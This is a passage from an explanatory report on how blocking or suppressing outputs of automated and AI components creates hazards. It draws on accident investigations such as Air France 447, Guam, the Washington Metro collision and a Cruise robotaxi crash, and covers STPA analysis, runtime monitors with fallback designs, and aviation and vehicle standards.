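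The other co-pilot responded to the brief warning by asking, "What is that?" BEA says he may not have recognised such a truncated warning, but thinks he more likely considered it irrelevant. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning in the similar incidents BEA studied also thought it surprising and irrelevant. A longer warning might have been more convincing, and recovery would have been fairly easy at that point, but nobody can know how the crew would have responded.

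At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the co-pilot kept pulling the nose up. The warning stopped when all the measured speeds became invalid. By then the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling through about 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet per minute. The captain had just returned from his rest break, less than three minutes before impact, and the stall warning was silent even though the stall was severe.

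About half a minute later, the co-pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right way to begin a recovery. The angle of attack decreased, the speed measurements became valid, and the stall warning returned. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that pushing the nose down caused the stall and pulling it up cured it.

BEA counted ten returns of the warning after 2:11:45 but linked only two of them to nose-up inputs, whereas popular accounts sometimes imply that this link held throughout the descent. The recordings cannot show whether the pilots connected the warning with their inputs. The pilots had already failed to respond correctly during 54 seconds of continuous warning, so the 60-knot rule did not cause the stall, but it may have made the stall much harder to understand.

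Blocking warnings that may be spurious is reasonable when an aircraft is parked or taxiing, since there is too little airflow to position the sensors reliably. But an airliner cannot keep flying at 60 knots. If its instruments show that speed in flight, either they have failed or the aircraft is in extreme trouble. The crew needs to know in both cases, and they get no alert if the warning is blocked.

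### Guidance that vanished and came back

The same crew lost and regained guidance from the flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's main display that show which way to steer. The computers behind the bars compare three sources of airspeed and other air data, and remove the bars if they classify fewer than two as valid. Because the crew had not switched the flight director off, the bars returned automatically once two sources had agreed for about a second.

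| Time | Vertical guidance from the bars |
|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Hold the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

The bars therefore indicated a climb for 49 of the 54 seconds of continuous stall warning. BEA cites laboratory research in which people who received conflicting signals tended to follow what they saw over what they heard. It concluded only that the bars may have led the crew to believe that their actions were appropriate. The recordings do not show whether the co-pilot was looking at the bars. BEA also had to reconstruct the bars' position, which it could do only approximately for some periods because the recorder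 did not store the speed from one of the three sources.

On Flight 447, the greater danger came from automatically restoring an output after blocking it. Two airspeed sources can agree because both are right or because ice has blocked both probes. BEA warns that crews may re-engage the autopilot when the flight director bars return, even if the matching speeds are wrong. The procedure for unreliable airspeed tells pilots to switch the flight director off, but the Flight 447 pilots never began it. The experiments on lost guidance described earlier did not test guidance that repeatedly disappears and returns, which may be harder to cope with than losing it once.

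BEA describes the accident as a chain of events, from the blocked probes and the co-pilot's inappropriate inputs to the crew's failure to recognise the stall. It recommended that the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require reviews of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds, and of when the flight director should reappear. EASA had already ordered a change to A330 flight manuals in late 2010, telling crews what to do if the flight director bars reappeared after an airspeed failure. It later required software that prevents crews from engaging the autopilot while airspeeds are unreliable. European rules also required airline pilots to train in preventing and recovering from loss of control. These measures deal mainly with what crews do after guidance fails, and do not remove the 60-knot cut-off.

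### Guam: a warning zone with almost nothing left in it

The Guam accident involved long-term suppression by an organisation. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill about three nautical miles from the runway while approaching Guam's airport at night in rain. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The radio beam that normally gives vertical guidance to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, levelling off at a series of minimum altitudes, but they descended too early.

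Air traffic control had conventional software designed to warn controllers of this situation, using low-altitude alerts like those Allendoerfer and colleagues studied. But Guam's installation had produced many nuisance alerts, and the FAA had inhibited it within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, so alerts remained possible only in a ring one nautical mile wide, about 4 percent of the original area and far from any aircraft about to land.

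The US investigators' simulation showed that, without the inhibition, the controller would have received an alert about a minute before impact. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that a response takes at least 20 seconds, so the alert would probably have come early enough if the controller had noticed it and passed it on promptly. The crew received only the warnings from the aircraft's own equipment, the most urgent of which came in the last few seconds, and they began to abandon the approach too late.

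The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and carry out the approach properly, and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. The contributing factors were the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training, and the FAA's intentional inhibition of the warning system and poor management of it. Suppression is therefore more prominent in the official explanation of this accident than in that of the Tempe accident, even though the warning was only a backup for the crew.

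The FAA had good reason to reduce nuisance alerts, but it removed nearly all alerts when it needed to remove only those that normal approaches triggered. A smaller inhibited zone, or more accurate minimum altitudes for the approach path, could have reduced nuisance alerts while keeping the alerts for aircraft flying too low near the hills.

### Washington: alarms that staff had come to disregard

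On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train under automatic control hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing the driver and eight passengers. The control system, which did not use machine learning, located trains through electrical circuits in the track. One circuit had failed to detect the stopped train, so the system treated the line ahead as clear and kept sending speed commands to the train behind.

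The circuit had been failing to detect trains for five days, since technicians replaced a component. Most trains were moving fast enough to coast through the faulty section and be detected again on the other side. The train that stopped there was under manual control and moving slowly enough to come to rest entirely within the section.

The control centre's computers raised alarms when a section failed to report a passing train. But such alarms were so frequent, and so often cleared without any action, that staff had come to disregard them, with much the same effect as if the designers had suppressed the warning.

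The investigators determined that the probable cause was the failure of the track circuit equipment and Metro's failure to adopt throughout its network a test that could have found the fault. Metro's engineers had developed the test after near-collisions in 2005. Contributing factors included a poor safety culture and inadequate maintenance and monitoring of the train control system.

This is the cry-wolf effect in real operations. Students in the laboratory experiments had seconds to decide whether a single alarm was true, but Metro's staff had five days, during which the same section kept failing. They did not need to respond urgently to every alarm to find the fault; a daily list of the sections with the most alarms might have been enough. The investigators recommended an automatic check for trains that disappear from the system, with alerts that would lead staff to stop or slow other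 trains immediately.

### San Francisco: a fallback that moved the car

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi braked but still struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

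Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software was programmed to move the car out of traffic after such a collision. A side camera had captured part of the pedestrian's legs, but the learned perception software failed to identify or track her, so the system had no signal to keep the car where it was.

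This crash is included, although nobody had suppressed a warning, because it shows a fallback causing harm after the system had interrupted its ordinary driving. Pulling over is often better than stopping in a lane, where a driverless car can delay a fire engine. But pulling over is safe only if the car has correctly detected what is around and beneath it, and its detection is least reliable after a collision. A car that stays still after any contact with a person will sometimes block traffic, but that is much less harmful than dragging someone.

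Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their behaviour after a collision. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because regulators said it had withheld information about the dragging. Consultants working on Cruise's behalf explained the software failure, so their account deserves more caution than a public investigator's findings, but the car's visible movement is not in dispute.

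### What the accidents have in common

| Accident | Output or fallback involved | Time in which a different response could have helped | Place in the official or commissioned findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Hard braking | 1.2 seconds | Emergency braking rule increased the risk |
| Air France 447 | Stall warning and guidance bars | Up to about 4 minutes | Possible sources of confusion |
| Guam | Low-altitude alert to the controller | About a minute | Contributing factor |
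| Washington | Alarms about lost trains | Five days | Poor monitoring was a contributing factor |
| San Francisco | Pulling over after a collision | A few seconds | Direct cause of the dragging |

In the first four accidents, something else had created the danger before a warning was missing or ignored. The Korean Air crew had descended too low, and the track circuit in Washington had failed to detect a train. Suppression then removed a chance to recover, which helps explain why investigators rarely name it as the main cause. But a backup exists for when something else has already gone wrong, so its absence deserves more weight than its place in a list of causes may suggest.

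The claim that a different response would have helped is much stronger in some cases than in others. At Tempe, it rests largely on the physics of braking. At Guam, it also depends on a controller noticing an alert and the crew obeying the controller. For Air France 447, it depends on a confused crew responding to a longer warning after not responding to 54 seconds of it. The claim is least speculative for the dragging in San Francisco, which would not have happened if the car had stayed still.

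The official conclusions do not show how much suppression contributed to each accident. US investigators state a probable cause, while the BEA set out a succession of events, and neither method assigns a share of responsibility to each factor. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes missed opportunities look more obvious than they did to the people involved.

### Why five accidents cannot give a rate

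Investigators study accidents, so their reports contain little information about the occasions when the same rule worked. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. If one fatal crash in 50,000 circuits were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between about one in 9,000 and one in 2 million. Even that wide range understates the uncertainty, because the crash is the reason for doing the calculation. The range also covers fatal crashes of any kind, whereas the relevant rate is how often action suppression delayed braking for a real obstacle.

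In its recall, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even the lower figure is well beyond the distance its driverless fleet had covered, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions.

BEA compared Air France 447 with 13 other cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed data in cruise. The stall warning activated nine times in those cases. The crews generally kept a steady attitude or descended, so losing airspeed data did not normally lead to disaster. But these flights provide little evidence about the 60-knot rule, which matters only when an aircraft is already in a deep stall or its probes have failed very badly.

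Investigating these accidents also cannot establish how many others suppression prevented. If Uber's one-second delay kept a car from braking for a shadow while a truck followed close behind, the trip ended normally and nobody investigated. The same is true of a flight on which suppression spared the crew a distracting false stall warning. Comparing these accidents only with a system that never makes mistakes would therefore exaggerate the case against suppression.

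Before anyone was hurt, Uber's engineers could have checked the logged recordings of every occasion on which the system suppressed braking to see whether the obstacle was real, whether the operator intervened, and what was behind the car. A few hundred such cases would have shown how often the delay prevented needless braking and how often it used up time that the car needed.

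## Why safety engineers analyse these hazards at the level of the whole system

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the accidents they want to prevent and look for ways the design could cause them. When a system can suppress outputs, they have to examine the whole system rather than just the monitor and the learned component separately, because each can meet its specification while the two together cause an accident.

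### When every part works as specified

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several examples from conventional software. In one, a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. Reversing an engine's thrust in flight is dangerous, so the aircraft's software blocked the thrust reversers until switches on the landing gear registered weight on the wheels. The soft touchdown did not activate the switches. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment. According to the handbook, the block worked as designed and the pilots did what normally slows the aircraft.

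A fallback can fail for the same reason that the system needs it. In 2013, a lithium-ion battery malfunctioned on an aircraft that had fans and valves to remove smoke. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the fans and valves, so they could not direct the smoke away from the cabin.

Blocking or suppressing AI outputs creates system-level hazards, which are dangerous conditions that arise from how components, people and surroundings interact, even if each component meets its specification. A learned component with a monitor can easily create one. Suppose a specification allows a runway monitor to reject 2 percent of correct outputs. One monitor could meet it by rejecting every fiftieth image on every approach, which hardly matters. Another could meet it by rejecting nothing on 49 approaches and every image on the fiftieth, in fog, which leaves that approach without guidance.

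In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) classify such events, including Air France 447, as system failures rather than component failures. They blame many system failures on engineers who draw the system's boundary too narrowly, leaving out the people and organisations around the machine. Safeguards can also add hazards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system for an aircraft's electronics bay, whose own failures engineers must then analyse.

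They also claim that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements, and that the fault has always been in the requirements themselves. This is too sweeping if it includes accidents caused by poor maintenance or pilot error, but it is a good reason to question a monitor's specification as well as its test results.

### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

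Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find hazards of this kind. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, with which commands and on the basis of what feedback.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
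4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about.

Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls. The Tupolev's software had a wrong model, because it treated an aircraft on the runway as if it were still flying. A pilot's mental model can be wrong in the same way.

Leveson and Thomas use an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes to illustrate four ways a control action can be unsafe, all of which suppression can cause.

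| How the action is unsafe | Automatic wheel brakes | Suppressed AI output or its fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking after landing | A monitor rejects a real pedestrian, and the car does not brake |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Braking during a normal take-off | A car stops on a motorway because its monitor rejected a correct image |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | A car waits for confirmation and brakes too late, as at Tempe |
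| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | A warning stops while the danger remains, as on Air France 447 |

A monitor's decision to block is also a control action, so it needs the same analysis. The monitor can fail to block a wrong output, block a correct one, block too late, keep blocking after the fault has passed, or restore an output too soon.

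Engineers using STPA assume the worst case. They record missing automatic braking as unsafe even if the pilots can brake by hand, because the pilots may not react in time. This is useful when analysing suppression, since designers can easily assume that a fallback will work when needed. But nearly every monitor threshold creates one hazard if set too high and another if set too low, and STPA gives no probabilities for choosing between them. Engineers still need to calculate the expected harm of blocking an output.

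Leveson and Thomas say that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause of accidents that those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. However, they developed STPA themselves, and for evidence they refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. The more modest claim, that STPA finds hazards an analysis of component failures would miss, follows from how the method works.

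### An analysis of camera-based landing guidance

Engineers have flown landing guidance based on neural networks. The FAA's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) reports on a project with the Swiss company Daedalean. According to a press release carried by AVweb (2022), the system recognised runways from its training data and others it had not been trained on. The project evaluated it as a backup for GPS and other navigation aids in small aircraft.

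*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a similar design in enough detail to analyse. A neural network finds the runway in each camera image. Conventional software then tracks the runway's corners from frame to frame and estimates the aircraft's position. The following analysis applies a simplified form of STPA to this design, assuming that a pilot flies the aircraft using the guidance on a display.

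The losses to prevent are death or injury and damage to the aircraft. Three hazards could lead to them:

- H1: The aircraft leaves the safe approach path.
- H2: The aircraft keeps descending near the ground while the pilot has neither reliable guidance nor a clear view of the runway.
- H3: The pilot manoeuvres abruptly near the ground.

The pilot steers the aircraft and decides whether to continue the landing or go around (abandon the landing and climb away). The display, the other instruments and the view outside give the pilot feedback. Six checks are placed between the network and the display: the network's confidence score, the geometric consistency of its output, a health monitor, a comparison with other navigation sources, and two management systems.

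Checks that may look harmless individually can block many more correct outputs when combined. If each of six checks wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct outputs, independently of the others, the chance that a correct output passes all six is 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent. The chain therefore blocks nearly 6 percent of correct outputs, even though every check meets a 1 percent limit.

The effect of losing guidance depends on the aircraft's height. This table assumes a speed of 130 knots and a 3-degree descent.

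| What happens | Time to the aiming point on the runway | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance vanishes at 950 feet | 83 seconds | The pilot has time to use another source or go around, but a frozen display could hide the loss (H1) |
| Guidance vanishes at 200 feet | 17 seconds | If the pilot takes ten seconds to respond, the aircraft descends 115 feet (H2) |
| Guidance flickers from 500 feet down | 44 seconds at first | The pilot waits for it to return, or makes sharp corrections as the indicated position jumps (H2, H3) |

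A pilot on a standard instrument approach must usually see the runway by a height of 200 feet or go around, so a pilot who loses guidance there should already be prepared to climb. The worst case is when a pilot glimpses the runway, decides to continue, and then enters a patch of fog as the camera's guidance disappears.

Flickering guidance could be worse than a complete loss, because a complete loss gives the pilot a clear reason to go around, while guidance that keeps returning gives the pilot repeated reasons to continue. If the software fills the gaps by projecting the aircraft's last known movement forward, the display looks steady even as the position becomes less certain. At 130 knots, an aircraft travels 200 metres during three seconds of projection.

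Going around is also a control action, and the unsafe case is when the pilot doesn't do it. *GBAS CAT III L1 Safety Assessment*, which concerns a conventional satellite landing system, lists the case of a pilot who continues an approach after losing guidance. It assumes that the pilot will go around, so it gives the loss of guidance a lower severity rating. That assumption is reasonable for trained crews with a clear warning, but an engineer using STPA would still ask why a pilot might continue. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give several reasons why people supervise automation poorly, including confusion about its mode, dependence on it, alarm fatigue and loss of skill through lack of practice.

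The analysis leads to requirements such as these:

1. When guidance is lost, the display must remove it and alert the pilot within a fixed time. It must never freeze. (H1, H2)
2. Before the aircraft descends below a set height, the system must confirm that a second, independent source of guidance is working. Otherwise the pilot goes around while there is plenty of room. (H2)
3. Below that height, guidance that has disappeared must stay off for the rest of the approach. (H2, H3)
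4. Instructions for the go-around must not depend on the camera. (H2)
5. Engineers must limit how long a run of rejections can last, as well as the average rejection rate, and test both limits in fog, rain and glare. (H2)

These requirements can conflict. Keeping guidance off after it disappears prevents flicker, but it turns a brief false rejection into a complete loss of guidance. If this happened on one approach in 1,000, an airport with 300 such landings a day would have an unnecessary go-around about every three days. A go-around adds workload and brings the aircraft back into traffic, so the designers would have to reduce false rejections before adopting this requirement. They could also let the software bridge gaps of a fraction of a second and remove the guidance only if a gap lasts longer.

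Neither the network's accuracy nor the monitor's average rejection rate measures these hazards. *Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off* (2024) recommends STPA for camera-guided drones for a similar reason, since poor light or a partly hidden landing pad can affect the whole aircraft through the components that depend on the camera.

### Designs that supply a usable fallback

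The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but less trusted controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha explained the approach in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller had a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747. A monitor switches to the backup if the main controller is about to take the aircraft into a state the backup could not handle.

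The monitor must switch to the backup while there is still enough distance for the backup to slow the aircraft. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, used STPA to plan a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind another. They point out that the aircraft could be at a permitted distance but closing too fast to avoid a collision. Suppose the minimum separation is 50 metres, the aircraft is closing at 20 metres per second, and the backup can reduce that speed by 2 metres per second every second. The backup needs 100 metres to stop the aircraft closing (20² / (2 × 2)), so the monitor must switch while the two aircraft are at least 150 metres apart. At 120 metres, the separation would still be above the minimum, but the backup could no longer keep it there.

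Some false rejections are therefore unavoidable. At 150 metres the network might have been about to slow down by itself, but the monitor has to intervene before that is clear. A backup that brakes harder would let the monitor intervene later and less often, so improving the backup can reduce false rejections without changing the network.

Hobbs and colleagues prefer a monitor that corrects the network's command to one that replaces it. The monitor sends the aircraft the safe command closest to the one the network asked for. If h is the safety margin, the command must satisfy

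rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) is zero when no margin remains and increases with the margin. For example, if α(h) is 0.1 × h per second, a spare distance of 100 metres may shrink by up to 10 metres per second, but a spare distance of 10 metres by only 1 metre per second. The monitor hardly interferes while there is room, and tightens its limits gradually as the aircraft approaches the boundary. This works for steering and speed commands, where a small correction makes sense. It doesn't help with a rejected runway position, because the monitor does not know what the correct position is.

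*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) lists conditions for switching to a backup safely. The monitor needs trustworthy inputs, and engineers must verify the monitor, the switch and the backup to a higher standard than the AI. They must also show that no failure of the AI can make the monitor fail. These conditions are hard to meet for landing guidance. A simple, verified autopilot can hold a course, but it cannot land without knowing where the runway is. If the camera was the only source of the runway's position, the backup can only climb away.

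Independent sensors can supply the missing position. A radio landing beam and GPS both work in fog that blocks the camera's view. But many small airports have no landing beam, and jamming can disable GPS. If GPS fails, the camera's guidance becomes more important, but the monitor has one less way to check it. Designers should decide in advance whether to show a position they can no longer cross-check or leave the pilot without one. They could also set a higher minimum height for approaches that rely on the camera alone.

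A degraded mode keeps part of the service. If the camera can still locate the runway's centreline but cannot estimate the distance to the runway, the display could keep the sideways guidance and remove the vertical guidance. This fails if the pilot does not notice the change and assumes the full service is still available.

Handing control to a person requires that the person be ready and have time to respond. In Hobbs and colleagues' plan, a fault in the monitor automatically gives control to a safety pilot. The flights take place by day, in good weather, well above the ground and clear of other traffic. These are sensible precautions for a test, but they mean that a successful handover would be little evidence that one would work at 200 feet in fog. Hobbs and colleagues also ask how much margin would keep a separate protective system from taking control too often and ending the test.

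A safety argument should include reasons why a fallback might fail. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a template for such arguments, with separate guards for the surroundings, the health of the system and its behaviour, and recovery actions for when a guard intervenes. The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and fog would be an obvious one for landing guidance.

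### "Safe use of AI" or "safe AI"

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI", a distinction they take from Winther and Fredriksen. They reason that testing alone cannot give enough assurance, so engineers must also understand how a component works. Because nobody understands a large neural network well enough for this, they say engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and rely on external checks, diverse components and several layers of defence. They want regulators to assess the deployed system in its setting instead of the model alone.

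The argument is strongest where a simple check exists. A conventional program can verify that a steering command stays within limits, whatever network produced it. Perception is harder to check, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for it may also need AI. They want such guards to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. But to demonstrate this, engineers must establish the error rate of a learned component, which is the problem Bloomfield and Rushby set out to avoid. They suggest surrounding the AI-based guards with simpler ones, with conventional software as the outermost layer. Each layer may add false rejections, as the six checks on landing guidance illustrate.

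A system-level analysis also needs the error rate of the component it protects. Take the monitor from the earlier worked example, which catches 90 percent of errors and rejects 2 percent of correct outputs, and connect it to a good network and a poor one:

| Network's error rate | Wrong outputs that get through (% of all outputs) | Outputs blocked (% of all outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.1% |
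| 20% | 2% | 19.6% |

With the poor network, 200 times as many wrong outputs get through, and the system needs its fallback for nearly one output in five. An STPA diagram would look the same for both networks, since each is a single box with the same connections. The safeguards could therefore look convincing on the diagram even when a component is weak. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) tries to correct this with DeepSTPA, which adapts STPA to the characteristics of machine learning, and demonstrates it on systems including an automatic emergency brake trained by trial and error. Hobbs and colleagues' analysis finds that missed dangers and false alarms need to be limited but leaves designers to set the acceptable rates.

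In a 2025 report, the National Academies expect the rest of the system to compensate for errors in learned perception, but they also conclude that current components fall short of safety-critical standards and must be redesigned to keep their accuracy at verified levels in all intended conditions. They recommend setting an accuracy target for each component by weighing the cost of more training data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system. Targets should be stricter where errors do more harm. For a runway detector, that would mean measuring accuracy separately for the last few hundred feet of the approach in poor visibility.

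Engineers who build such systems have similar concerns. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who worked on machine learning for critical applications, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. One developer of perception systems objected that safety had moved from the model to the monitor, saying, "It should be the combination of the two that makes up safety." Another interviewee noted that checking outputs a second time lowers the share of real objects that the system detects. Monitors also use some of a car's limited computing power and can delay its response.

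Ten interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and a company that sells perception software has an interest in defending the model's role. But the interviews show a practical obstacle to the system-level approach. An engineer working on automated driving could not find out why a component failed because the supplier kept its details secret. Engineers in that position can put a monitor around the component, but they will struggle to predict which conditions would make both fail at once.

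Bloomfield and Rushby accept that AI components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure, and that both approaches have merit. It makes sense to start with the system. In the landing analysis, the most important figure is how often long runs of rejections occur near the ground in fog, and only tests of the network and monitor can provide it.

### What the aviation and road-vehicle rules require

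Aviation sets explicit limits on lost guidance. Jarraud explains in *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* that approach guidance must meet requirements for accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability, which are especially strict on the final segment. The integrity requirement limits undetected errors, and the continuity requirement limits unplanned interruptions. For satellite guidance on a standard precision approach, international standards allow a loss of integrity on no more than 2 approaches in 10 million and require an alert within 6 seconds. They also limit interruptions to 8 in a million for any 15-second period, or about one in 23,000 over the last 83 seconds of an approach.

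Designers therefore cannot meet the integrity limit simply by making the monitor stricter, because its false rejections count against continuity. These limits apply to conventional navigation systems, but they are a useful benchmark for a camera. Dario and colleagues' three monitors together rejected correct outputs on 31 percent of images. A rejected image is not the same as an interruption, but a camera with such monitors would fall far short of the continuity limit.

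The European rules also cover the pilot's role when a system fails. For one type of low-visibility approach, guidance from EASA (2022) calls for demonstrations of any guidance failure that pilots must recognise by looking outside, using the visual references that would be available on such an approach. It also requires applicants to investigate failures of ground-based navigation equipment, taking account of monitor thresholds and how long an alert takes.

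EASA's guidance on machine learning is less specific. AIN's *EASA Addresses AI Implementation in Updated Concept Paper* (2024) names Daedalean's visual landing system as one of the agency's examples. In the concept paper, EASA asks applicants for a safety assessment that includes the AI component, and for further protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup, if the remaining risk is too high. It sets no general limit on false rejections, so the acceptable rate depends on how severe a loss of the function would be. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expects runway-overrun alerts to be among the first applications. Pilots can still judge the landing themselves if such an alert fails, so these alerts are an easier starting point than guidance pilots cannot do without.

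ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a fault, because a function is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. These hazards include braking for a shadow and failing to respond to a pedestrian. The standard sets no universal rate of false activation, so manufacturers must set their own criteria for acceptable risk and show that the vehicle meets them. It allows them to reduce risk by restricting a function or handing control to the driver, but both measures make the function less available and can create hazards that need their own analysis.

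ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers derive requirements for the AI system from the vehicle's safety requirements, then choose data, tests and monitoring to meet them. This process can produce a limit on false rejections, but only if manufacturers have recognised in the vehicle-level analysis that blocking an output can be dangerous.

The US regulator NHTSA issued a rule on automatic emergency braking in 2024, with a general compliance date of September 2029. The rule includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system fails if it brakes harder than the driver's own braking would by 0.25 g or more. When NHTSA proposed the tests, it described them as a baseline and said they could not eliminate false activations. A car that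 braked needlessly once every 10,000 kilometres would almost certainly pass, because the tests cover only a short distance and two known situations.

The same rule requires a warning light when the car detects a malfunction, including a blocked sensor, or when the system reduces its own performance below the required level. This covers emergency braking that is unavailable for a whole journey. But if a working system discards one correct detection of a pedestrian, no light comes on and the driver has no reason to brake sooner.
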